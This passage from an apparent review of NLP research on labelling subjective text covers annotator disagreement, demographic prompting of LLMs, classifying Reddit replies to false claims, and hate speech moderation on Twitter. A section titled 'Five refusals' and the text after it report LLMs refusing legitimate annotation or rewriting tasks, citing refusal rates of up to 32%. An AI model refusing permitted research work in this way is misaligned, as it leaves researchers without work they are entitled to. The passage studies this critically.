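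The winning team fine-tuned an LLM and then filled its prompt with as many of the annotator's earlier labels as would fit. Those examples improved the results greatly, but details such as the annotator's age and gender made almost no difference. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), from the second-placed team, relied on ten examples per annotator in the prompt and found that the predicted individual labels could be combined into competitive distributions. A BERT-based system came third overall but was the best at predicting individual annotators' labels on the two smallest datasets, which had only four annotators each and included their written reasons for their labels.

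Irony is probably the closest of the four to moral language, and systems improved little on simple guessing there. The winner mispredicted 29% of individual labels, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common label, and no other team did significantly better than that guess. Predicting the distribution of votes was somewhat easier. The winner's predicted share of "ironic" votes was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a fixed guess. Every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't measure how well any system predicts labels from new annotators.

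Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested LLMs with no labelled examples and with five. They gave models of 8 to 671 billion parameters the original annotation guidelines and asked what share of annotators would say yes. On 1,000 random posts from a hate speech corpus, the best LLM without examples was off by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best with examples by 13.5. A DeBERTa model fine-tuned on the actual shares was off by 11.5.

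On 200 posts that had sharply divided the annotators, the order reversed. The best LLM was off by 17.0 points and DeBERTa by 25.6. But Ni and colleagues had selected posts on which the minority made up between a third and a half of the votes. Always answering "50%" would have been off by at most 16.7 points, which is less than any LLM's error.

In 95% of comparisons, asking an LLM for a percentage was a better way to predict which texts would divide people than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. An LLM may return the same label ten times only because it is consistent, even if people would disagree about the text.

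Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, did worse on the divisive texts than ordinary chat models built on the same base, outperforming them in only 18% of the comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two kinds of model diverged, and in 85% of them the R1 model reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. Asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their predictions, so reasoning itself wasn't the problem.

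### Asking for a group's view

A common shortcut is to tell the LLM to answer as a member of some group. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this in September 2026 with 23 open-weight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to five ratings of politeness, intimacy or offensiveness with the ratings that real groups of annotators gave.

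When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. For the chat versions, the average gap between White and Black annotators equaled moving about a fifth of the ratings one step on the five-point scale. Naming a group often made the match worse. Black annotators rated comments as slightly more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling a chat model to answer as a Black person raised its ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling the model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. Base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, moved closer to every group when the prompt named it. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction training causes the stereotypes.

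Adding more detail to the description doesn't reliably help. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of up to nine attributes on five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters. They report that agreement with annotators usually peaked at one to three attributes and fell with the full description. Part of that peak may be luck, because eight attributes can form 28 pairs and 56 triples but only one full set, and the best of 56 noisy scores will tend to beat a single one. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes at all, which is more convincing because this bias works against that result.

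The failure also occurs in large models. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, used GPT-5.2 to estimate how offensive, on average, three age groups found Reddit comments. The confidence intervals around its estimates contained the group's actual average in 12% of trials, and in 13% when the prompt named a group. When they used 200 human ratings to measure and correct the LLM's error, the figure rose to 95%, and the error for people over 50 fell by about four fifths.

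Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, are more optimistic. They argue that LLMs can often predict a group's average opinion better than human annotators can, even annotators from that group, because an LLM's estimates vary less. This is compatible with the other results, since an LLM can be more accurate than one person's noisy guess and still be consistently wrong in one direction. A few hundred real ratings would reveal such a bias.

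### Is disagreement error or information?

Researchers who merge labels treat disagreement as error, as does the Dawid–Skene model. The moralization test offers some support for this view. The experts agreed with one another more than the students did, and some students may have disagreed because they hadn't yet grasped the definition rather than because they held different moral views.

The opposing camp, which includes Ren, Ni, Leonardelli, Mehrotra and their colleagues, regards much disagreement as information that merging annotators' labels destroys. In one of Occhipinti and colleagues' examples, eight people rated a Reddit comment that attacks men for telling women what to do with their bodies. The four men chose ratings near the middle of the scale. Two of the women found the comment not offensive at all, one gave the middle rating and one found it very offensive. The men and women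 had the same average rating, which hides how divided the women were.

This camp's main statistical argument is that models can learn to predict disagreement, which would be impossible if it were random. Predictability rules out random slips but not consistent mistakes. An annotator who habitually skims past religious language is as predictable as one who has thought about it and doesn't consider it moral, and Ren and colleagues' model would learn both patterns in the same way.

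Whether a label has a right answer also depends on what it describes. Becker and colleagues invented their category, so they can reasonably tell a student that an answer is wrong. Nobody has that authority over whether a comment offends someone. Moral foundations fall in between, because the theory rules out some labels, but two foundations can be equally defensible for an ambiguous post.

Asking annotators to review the labels can separate some errors from real disagreements. For VariErr, one of the competition's datasets, four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether every label and explanation was valid. A label that nobody defends after reading the explanations was probably a mistake, while one that others accept, even if they chose differently, is a legitimate second reading. The second round took 7,732 judgments for 500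 items, so repeating it for a whole corpus of tweets would be expensive, but reviewing a few hundred disputed tweets would be enough to estimate how much of the disagreement is error.

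## Reddit replies to false political claims

*Long Live Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders and LLMs at classifying Reddit replies to false claims as "belief" (supporting or spreading the claim), "fact-check" (correcting it) or "other". Annotators can agree with each other because they share a convention that a label's name doesn't reveal, which matters a great deal in this task. The fine-tuned encoders did better on these data, and Lee and colleagues conclude that they are the more reliable choice, but much of their margin comes from information missing from the LLMs' prompt.

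The three claims come from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. The last column summarises the annotation guide:

| Topic | Claim | PolitiFact's rating | What counts as belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | One billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California | False | Outrage, anger at billionaires or politicians, calls to action |
| Health | Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against COVID-19 | Mostly False | Anger, ridicule, political humour, repeating the claim |
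| Immigration | Tattoos on Kilmar Ábrego García's knuckles prove that he belongs to the MS-13 gang | Pants on Fire | Saying that the tattoos are real gang markings, defending the post |

Lee and colleagues collected 65,173 comments. They gave GPT-4o the class definitions for each topic and used it to find comments that seemed to fit each class, and a person accepted or rejected its suggestions. This left 900 comments, 100 per class for each claim. Two annotators judged each comment without seeing the surrounding thread. They agreed on 83% of the comments (kappa = 0.75), and about 78% of their disagreements involved the "other" class.

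### The nine models

The test used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the comments into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats until every comment has been tested once. This gave the encoders 240 training comments per claim in each round. The LLMs received no examples, and their prompt asked for one of three labels: "spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" or "provides neutral or unrelated commentary".

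| F1 | Belief | Fact-check | Other | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
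| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| BART-MNLI | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

RoBERTa beats Haiku, the best prompted model, by 0.18 on belief, 0.11 on fact-checks and 0.08 on other comments. Sonnet, a larger model than Haiku from the same company, did worst on belief.

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. With three equally common classes, answering "belief" every time would give an F1 of 0.50 on belief. RoBERTa's 0.52 is better than that because RoBERTa also does well on the other two classes, but it is far from reliable on belief. BART-MNLI's macro-F1 of 0.33 is what random guessing would give. BART-MNLI is an older model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and Lee and colleagues call it a surprisingly strong baseline. They tested each label by inserting it after "This text is about", which is hardly a fair test of any model because it produces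 the ungrammatical hypothesis "This text is about spreads misinformation".

### When ridicule counts as belief

A comment on the bleach claim might read, "Got a cough? The president recommends a nice glass of Clorox." Under the annotation guide, this is ridicule or political humour, so it counts as belief. An LLM asked whether the comment "spreads misinformation" could reasonably label it "no", because the writer is joking.

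The joke also has some basis in fact. Calefati (2020) wrote in *No, Trump didn’t tell Americans infected with the coronavirus to drink bleach* that Trump never explicitly recommended drinking disinfectant, but did express interest in exploring whether it could be applied inside the body. Someone who mocks him for that may know what he actually said. The annotators' convention is also unclear here, since the paper lists mockery among the signs of belief and "humour or satire" among the signs of "other".

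The environment labels have a similar problem. A person can be furious at billionaires while knowing that this couple owns only a small fraction of the state's water. Anger is a poor sign of belief in general, according to *Angry but Accurate* (Choi and Ferrara, 2026), which used a fine-tuned DeBERTa to sort 264,737 tweets about COVID-19 into those supporting false claims and those opposing them. The opposing tweets were slightly angrier. A random opposing tweet would have a higher anger score than a random supporting tweet about 55% of the time. The classifier makes mistakes, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but the result doesn't support treating anger as a sign of belief.

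RoBERTa isn't given the label's name, but with about 80 training comments per class for each claim, it can learn that jokes about bleach usually count as belief. The LLMs had no such examples. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* (2026) describes a standard prompt for detecting a writer's stance, which includes the target. Here, the prompt didn't state the claim, so the LLM had to infer from a single comment which claim the comment was about and whether that claim was false. The Llama models were unlikely to manage this for the tattoo claim, because they came out in 2024 and Trump posted the altered picture in April 2025.

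Hidden conventions are common enough that *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) presents a way to look for them. One of its examples is a set of rules for deciding whether politicians are claiming credit for decisions made at European summits. The original coders, who trained together, reached an agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. Other people working from the published rules reached about 0.43, evidently because the rules left out part of the definition the original coders were using.

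*What is a protest anyway?* (2025) proposes a test that would detect this, in which two experts who have only the written rules and don't talk to each other should agree almost perfectly. Lee and colleagues' kappa is high, but it can't show whether outsiders given only the words "spreads misinformation" would have chosen the same labels.

### Labels that fit the annotations

Lee and colleagues also ran the LLMs with a different set of six labels for each claim. For the water claim, these were "outrage", "endorse", "fact-check", "scepticism", "meta" and "off-topic". A program then converted each answer to one of the three original classes, counting both "outrage" and "endorse" as belief. The new labels therefore gave the LLMs part of the annotators' convention without explaining it.

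Sonnet improved so much that it became the best prompted model on every topic:

| Macro-F1 | Haiku, generic labels | Sonnet, generic labels | Sonnet, topic-specific labels | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Health | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Immigration | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

RoBERTa still scores highest on all three topics, but its average lead over the best prompted model falls from 0.12 to 0.05. DistilBERT, the smaller encoder, averages 0.59, only slightly higher than Sonnet.

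RoBERTa no longer has an advantage on belief. Sonnet's F1 for that class averages 0.55 (0.72 for the environment, 0.46 for health and 0.47 for immigration), against RoBERTa's 0.52. The largest remaining gap is on "other", where Sonnet averages 0.51 and RoBERTa 0.64. Annotators also disagreed most on that class, so RoBERTa may have an advantage there from learning how they usually labelled borderline cases.

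The paper does not test whether the differences between RoBERTa and Sonnet with topic-specific labels are significant. On immigration, RoBERTa's lead of 0.07 over Haiku with generic labels was not significant. Its leads of 0.02 and 0.04 over Sonnet, on samples of the same size, probably aren't either. Its lead of 0.10 over Sonnet on health could be real.

The topic-specific comparison is a little unfair in both directions. Lee and colleagues wrote the labels after inspecting the annotated comments, including those in the test, so they had information that a researcher starting a new project wouldn't have. Six short labels can't reveal how individual comments were annotated, but "outrage" is a strong hint about what the annotators counted as belief. In a cleaner test, researchers would write the labels from the training comments in each round and score them only on the rest.

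On immigration, the scoring may have lowered the LLMs' results instead. Under the annotation guide, a comment pointing out that somebody edited the picture counts as a fact-check, but the paper's description of the labels puts "photoshop" under "other". If the scoring program followed that description, it marked an LLM wrong for correctly choosing "photoshop" for such a comment.

Clearer rules have improved LLM labels elsewhere too. In a scheme Tai and Li examined for classifying political violence in Pakistan, the discovery of a body with bullet wounds could count as an assassination even if nobody knew why the person had died. They required that the victim had been deliberately singled out, and rewrote the vague definition of the "other" category. On new documents, Llama 3.3 70B's F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. They left another weak category alone because nearly identical news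 reports had different reference labels, which rewording the rules could not fix.

However, a careful definition may not be enough to make up for a misleading label name. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved definitions to the wrong labels, so that "march" might have the definition of a rally. On news about protests, Mistral 7B followed the new definitions for only 11% of texts and gave the original label for 56%. Fine-tuning two LLMs on the original labels made them reproduce those labels more often, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but only one of the six fine-tuned versions clearly got better at following the definitions. These models had only 7 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may follow definitions more closely. Still, if jokes are supposed to count, "repeats or jokes about the claim" is a safer label than "spreads misinformation"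 with a definition that includes jokes.

The test couldn't show how well RoBERTa handles new claims, because it always trained on replies to the same three claims it was tested on. A platform facing a new false claim has no labelled replies to it yet, and what counts as belief varies by claim: anger for the water claim, literal assertion for the tattoo claim. Training on two claims and testing on the third would show how much carries over. RoBERTa would probably lose its lead in that test, since encoders did much worse on unfamiliar moral texts.

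### Five refusals

Lee and colleagues call Sonnet's failure on belief "a safety-alignment artefact, not a capacity limit". They suggest that safety training makes the model less likely to label a comment as spreading misinformation, and cite its outright refusals as evidence.

Sonnet refused to label 5 of the 900 comments. An older model, Sonnet 4, labelled all five, so they didn't count as missing answers. Even if all five had been belief comments, they would have made up under 2% of that class, too few to explain an F1 of 0.17.

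The refusals may not come from Sonnet 4's training either. Starting with the Claude 4 models, Anthropic's service returns a refusal when separate classifiers intervene, according to the company's *Handle streaming refusals*. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* suggests Sonnet 4 as a fallback for users who often get refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1, because Sonnet 4 "has different usage restrictions".

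A model could be reluctant to accuse people without ever refusing, so reluctance remains a possible explanation. Both it and the simpler explanation, that Sonnet took "spreads misinformation" literally, predict that Sonnet will do better when the label is "outrage", which isn't an accusation. The health results slightly favour the literal reading. The label that Lee and colleagues describe for belief in the health data, "insistence", isn't an accusation of spreading falsehoods, but it doesn't cover ridicule either, and Sonnet's macro-F1 rose by only 0.06, compared with 0.27 on the environment.

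The existing data could partly settle this. Lee and colleagues could divide the 300 belief comments into those that plainly assert the claim and those that only express anger or ridicule. A model that avoids applying the label should miss many of the plain assertions, while one that reads comments too literally should miss mostly the angry or mocking ones. They could also state the claim in the prompt and compare the labels "agrees with this claim" and "spreads misinformation" on the same comments. Attributing any remaining avoidance to safety training would require comparing versions of one model with and without that training, which is possible only for developers or with some open-weight models.

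Refusals do matter in other tasks. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine LLMs refused between 3% and 32% of requests to rewrite hate speech in harmless terms. In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), GPT-4o mini refused 144 of 487 items in a test on hateful memes, and the study scored every refusal as "hateful". With that many refusals, the scoring rule can change the result, because a refusal on a hateful meme counts as correct under this rule but would count as an error under a stricter one.

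### Ten datasets in five languages

Fine-tuning also did better in a broader benchmark, *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2026), which used ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. Fine-tuned encoders did best on six datasets and fine-tuned LLMs on the other four. Fine-tuning the LLMs beat prompting them in 28 of 33 cases.

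The prompted models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B. Maggini and colleagues left out larger and closed models because of budget and hardware limits and the need for reproducible results. Their benchmark therefore can't confirm Lee and colleagues' claim that small encoders beat much larger commercial LLMs.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. These are F1 scores weighted by how common each class is, with the best model in each cell and no labelled examples in the prompts:

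| Task | Fine-tuned encoder | Fine-tuned LLM | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) articles, English | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Harmful tweets about COVID-19, Arabic | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Harmful tweets about COVID-19, English | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Left, centre or right in news articles, English | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Fake news, English | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
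| Fake news, Spanish | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

Prompting does nearly as well as fine-tuning on one-sided articles and Arabic tweets, but very poorly on fake news. Maggini and colleagues attribute the fake news results to the small LLMs' limited world knowledge, which is plausible for English but can't fully explain the Spanish and Portuguese results. Half the items in those two datasets are fake, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. With the basic prompt, the three LLMs correctly classified only 15 to 34% of the Spanish items and 26 to 33% of the Portuguese ones.

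Something probably went wrong with the labels, as seems to have happened in Bucher and Martini's test on German anger. Mistral was right on 15% of the Spanish items, so if all its answers were readable, reversing them would have given about 85%, nearly as good as the best encoder. The benchmark counted unreadable answers as wrong, but Maggini and colleagues say there were few. One labelled example per class raised Qwen's accuracy on Spanish from 34% to 64%, though Mistral and Llama stayed below 20%. Qwen's gain also suggests a problem with the labels, because an example or two can show a model how to use them but can hardly teach it which Spanish news stories are true.

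## Hate speech in a full day of Twitter posts

A third of the comments in Lee and colleagues' test counted as belief, and half the Spanish news items in Maggini and colleagues' benchmark were fake. A platform that searches all its users' posts has a harder task, because the posts it is looking for are much rarer.

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation on Twitter*, measured how rare hate speech is. They started from all 375 million public tweets and retweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022. For each of eight languages, they drew 30,000 original tweets at random and 15,000 more weighted towards tweets that had quickly attracted likes and replies. They drew similar samples from four countries where most tweets were in English, bringing the total to 540,000 tweets.

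Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following Twitter's rules at the time. A tweet was hateful if it directly attacked a protected group, such as a religion or an ethnicity, or incited violence against one. Abuse aimed at anyone else counted only as offensive, and the hate speech rules didn't forbid it.

Of the 240,000 randomly drawn tweets in the eight languages, 706 (0.29%) were hateful. The share ranged from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French.

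Hateful tweets are so rare that an annotator who wrongly marked one harmless tweet in 300 would produce more false hate labels than there are hateful tweets. Tonneau, the first author, reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, and this seems to have changed many labels. The basic rule was a majority vote, but in a breakdown of 423 hateful tweets, 169 had received that label from only one of the three annotators. So the reference labels depend partly on Tonneau's reading of the policy. Tweets that no annotator had called hateful did not get this review, and a classifier that correctly flagged hate among them would have been marked wrong.

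### What 0.29% does to precision

Suppose that a classifier finds 90% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags only 2% of the others. On a dataset that was half hateful, its precision would be 98%. On 100,000 tweets with the prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues found, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (290 tweets) | 261 | 29 |
| Not hateful (99,710 tweets) | 1,994 | 97,716 |

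Precision is 261 / 2,255, or about 12%, so seven out of eight flags are wrong.

The general rule is easiest to write with ratios:

hateful / harmless among flagged tweets = (hateful / harmless among all tweets) × (recall / false positive rate)

Here the first ratio on the right is 290 / 99,710, or 0.0029, and the second is 0.90 / 0.02, or 45. Their product is 0.13, so the flagged pile contains 13 hateful tweets for every 100 harmless ones. For half the flags to be correct, the second ratio would have to be 344. A classifier with 90% recall would then need a false positive rate of at most 0.26%.

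The same classifier would also seem much better in some languages than in others. With the same error rates in both languages, its precision would be 21% on French tweets and 5% on Portuguese ones.

### The Perspective API and the open-source encoders

For each language, Tonneau and colleagues tested up to five of the most downloaded open-source hate speech classifiers, mostly small encoders. They also tested the Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for several kinds of abuse, and used its score for attacks on people's identity. Other groups had trained all these models on other data, and Tonneau and colleagues didn't fine-tune them further, so the test was out-of-domain. It doesn't show how well an encoder would do after training on a random sample of the same day's tweets.

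Finding 500 hateful tweets by random sampling would be expensive. The 30,000 random English tweets contained 58, so several annotators would have to label each of about 260,000 tweets. That is why most training sets come from keyword searches or other sources with a lot of hate speech, and why some now include texts that LLMs labelled or wrote.

The study evaluated these models by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks texts. With the tweets sorted from highest to lowest score, it is the average of the precision at each hateful tweet's position. If the only two hateful tweets are in 2nd and 10th place, the precisions are 1/2 and 2/10, and the average is 0.35. Unlike AUC, average precision depends on how common hateful tweets are, and a random order would get roughly their share of all tweets.

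The Perspective API ranked tweets best in all eight languages. The last column compares its average precision with that of a random order:

| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Annotator agreement (kappa) | Average precision | Multiple of random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.51 | 0.31 | about 50 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.36 | 0.28 | about 90 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.38 | 0.21 | about 200 |
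| German | 74 | 0.62 | 0.12 | about 50 |
| English | 58 | 0.42 | 0.11 | about 60 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.43 | 0.08 | about 30 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.43 | 0.08 | about 60 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.65 | 0.02 | about 4 |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that performance is especially poor for non-European languages. This is clearly true of Turkish and, to a lesser degree, of Arabic. The Indonesian score is low mainly because hate speech was so rare in the sample. Relative to a random ordering of posts, the API did about as well in Indonesian as in English. Annotators agreed more on Turkish than on any other language, so unclear labels probably don't explain the Turkish result.

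Tonneau and colleagues picked the best model for each language on the same tweets they used to report its score. This flatters the winner a little, especially where a few dozen hateful tweets decide the ranking. But one model won in all eight languages, so luck can't explain much of its lead. (In a separate sample from the United States, an English BERT model came first, with an average precision of 0.07.)

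The API will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and users will get no help moving to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. Tonneau and colleagues have published their models' scores, so others can still check this comparison, but once the API closes, nobody will be able to run the comparison's best classifier on new tweets.

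### GPT-5.1 with a broader definition

The only LLM in the study was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025. Its prompt contained a definition of hate speech, five kinds of example and an instruction to answer 1 or 0. Tonneau and colleagues report that the model reached high recall only with very low precision.

At this prevalence, GPT-5.1 could have low precision even if it flagged only a small share of ordinary tweets. With 90% recall on the English sample, for example, a false positive rate of 1.6% would lower precision to 10%.

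The prompt may also have caused some of the false positives. The annotators were looking for tweets that directly attack a protected group or incite violence against it. The prompt also counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, and its protected characteristics included age, disability and serious disease, which don't appear in the study's summary of the annotators' rules. If 1% of harmless tweets met the prompt's definition but not the annotators', GPT-5.1 could follow its instructions perfectly and still produce more than three false positives for every hateful tweet in the data. A prompt containing the annotators' codebook would have been a fairer test, and a more informative one given how much the wording mattered for Reddit replies to false claims.

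The study's error analysis covers the supervised models but not GPT-5.1. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were offensive but not hateful, and these often outnumbered the hateful ones. Many of the other mistakes were tweets that quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, and some depended on context or a small change in spelling.

### Half of the hate in the top 3.2%

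None of these classifiers could safely delete tweets by itself, but their scores are useful. Across the languages, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In 100,000 tweets with an average prevalence of hate speech, this top group would contain 3,200 tweets, of which 145 would be hateful.

This would be a terrible rule for automatic deletion because it would remove 21 harmless tweets for every hateful one. It would still help human moderators a lot in choosing what to read. One in 22 of the tweets they read would be hateful, compared with one in 345 if they read at random.

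A score for each tweet is more useful to moderators than a yes or no. The hypothetical classifier with 90% recall flagged 2,255 tweets out of 100,000, of which 261 were hateful. If moderators have time for only 500 of the flagged tweets and review them in random order, they will find about 58 of the hateful ones. With scores, they can start with the highest-scoring tweets, where hateful ones are more concentrated, and continue until they run out of time. The platform can also lower the cut-off when it hires more moderators, without changing the classifier.

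Moderators can do better still by taking a tweet's reach into account. Two thirds of the hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% got 80% of all such interactions. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated a queue with this order:

priority = hate score × log(1 + interactions so far)

A tweet with a hate score of 0.9 and no interactions gets a priority of 0. One with a score of 0.5 and 20 interactions gets 1.5, so a moderator sees it first.

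In the simulation, three moderators read each tweet, at 100 tweets per hour. The staff that Twitter reported for late 2023 would have prevented about a quarter of the interactions with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing 80% of these interactions in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. With one moderator per tweet, it would cost 2.6%. Preventing 80% in English alone would cost 1.3% with three moderators per tweet.

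These results are optimistic in two ways. The simulated moderators recognise every hateful tweet they read, while the study's annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The simulation also uses the interactions from the first ten minutes twice, to decide which tweets to review and to count how much exposure the review prevented, even though those interactions happen before the review. The estimate therefore holds only if popularity in the first ten minutes predicts later popularity well.

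### How an LLM could supply a score

The simulation used only supervised models, because GPT-5.1 had answered with a bare 1 or 0. An LLM can rank texts too, in at least three ways:

- **Token probabilities.** Chen and colleagues' method for GPT-4o-mini would also work with the hate speech prompt, as long as the company that runs the model makes the probabilities of the answers 1 and 0 available.
- **A rating.** The prompt can ask for a number from 0 to 100. The risk is that the LLM gives the same few round numbers again and again. If 2% of all tweets get a 95, moderators with time for 0.5% have no way to choose among them.
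- **Repeated answers.** GPT-5.1 ran with some randomness, so one could ask ten times and count the yeses. This gives only 11 different scores and costs ten times as much.

For a reading list, the scores only have to rank tweets correctly, so a score of 0.8 doesn't need to mean an 80% chance that the tweet is hate speech.

A platform could also use an encoder to select the top-scoring 3.2% of tweets and an LLM to recheck them. About 4.5% of the selected tweets are hateful, so an LLM with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate would reach a precision of 68%. But the encoder would select the most confusing tweets, including much of the merely offensive content. If the LLM wrongly flagged 20% of the non-hateful ones, its precision at the same recall would be only 18%. Tonneau and colleagues didn't test this combination, though their data would allow it.

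### Sarcasm

Encoders and LLMs can also make different mistakes on the same texts. In *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) studied this using 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site where users write short entries under a shared title. Under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach, one entry calls them brothers who got tired fleeing a war and deserve some time by the sea. The words are kind, but the annotators read them as mockery and labelled the entry hateful. Sarcasm can also be harmless, as in an entry saying that minibus and taxi drivers rule the world, written under a title asking whether the Freemasons or the Jews do.

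Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained two encoders, BERTurk and XLM-RoBERTa, on two older Turkish hate speech datasets, from 2021 and 2024. They gave GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B a definition of hate speech in Turkish and no examples. The percentages below follow from the accuracy and recall that they report:

| Model | Literal hate found | Literal harmless entries flagged | Sarcastic hate found | Sarcastic harmless entries flagged |
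|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, 2021 data | 82% | 20% | 40% | 23% |
| BERTurk, 2024 data | 79% | 15% | 37% | 14% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, 2021 data | 66% | 14% | 32% | 27% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, 2024 data | 68% | 9% | 29% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 26% | 82% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 42% | 76% | 60% |

The encoders missed most of the sarcastic hate. Metin and Keküllüoğlu trained each of the four versions five times with different random starting points, and all 20 models missed the same 23 of the 94 entries, so borderline cases don't explain the misses. The LLMs found most of the sarcastic hate but also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, often political comments or criticism.

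The F1 scores on the sarcastic entries are weak evidence that LLMs handle sarcasm better than encoders. GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and Llama 0.62, against 0.39 to 0.48 for the encoders. But nearly half of those entries are hateful, so a program that labeled every entry hateful would score 0.64, higher than Llama.

The difference between recall and the false positive rate is more informative. On sarcastic entries, it is 27 percentage points for GPT-4.1, 23 for BERTurk with the 2024 data and 16 for Llama. On literal entries, it is 73 points for GPT-4.1 and 64 for the same BERTurk model. So sarcasm reduced this difference by more than 40 points for both models, and much of the contrast between them comes from how readily each assigns the positive label. A lower threshold would presumably make BERTurk's errors more like GPT-4.1's. Metin and Keküllüoğlu warn against using their results to rank the two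 kinds of model.

The false positive rates also can't be applied to a whole platform, because the researchers picked titles where hostility towards Greeks, Jews or refugees was likely. In their sample, 52% of the entries are hateful, compared with 0.5% of the Turkish tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' sample. Both LLMs are much less capable than the best models of December 2026, which may be better at recognising a joke.

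### When datasets define hate differently

Most hate speech classifiers rely on posts labelled under someone else's definition. Some laws cover only incitement to violence or crime, while many platforms and researchers also count slurs, demeaning generalisations or calls to exclude a group. An encoder fine-tuned under one definition can therefore misclassify posts under another.

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a text contains from whether it counts as hate. Their LLM answers ten yes-or-no questions about each text but is never asked whether the text is hate speech. The first question is whether the text targets a person or group for a protected characteristic, and the second is whether it is derogatory or hostile. Others cover features such as dehumanising language, calls for exclusion and incitement to violence. A decision tree, a short sequence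 of if-then rules, then turns the answers into a label.

The tree learns its rules from labelled examples, so it can fit each dataset's definition. For a dataset that follows a strict law, it might flag a text only if the text has a protected target and calls for violence. For one that follows a platform's policy, a protected target and a slur might be enough. The tree's input is ten yes-or-no answers, which allow only 1,024 combinations and don't include the words of the text, so it can't easily memorise keywords or odd labels. A person can also read the rules to see why the tree flagged a post.

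The first question seems well suited to the most common error on Twitter, which was giving high hate scores to offensive tweets that attacked no protected group. Whether it would help depends on how reliably the LLM answers it, especially when the target is only implied.

Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with fine-tuned models and with ordinary zero-shot prompts on several datasets. Fine-tuning usually performed best when the training and test texts came from the same dataset, though its lead shrank with larger models. When they came from different datasets, the checklist's performance declined less.

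A method that loses less accuracy on new data can still be less accurate there if it started from a lower score. Girón and colleagues say the checklist matched or beat fine-tuning on other datasets for several of the training sets and models they tried, so it did worse with the others. The tree also needs some labelled examples of the definition it should follow, and the LLM has to answer ten questions about every text instead of one.

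## Money, time and energy per classified text

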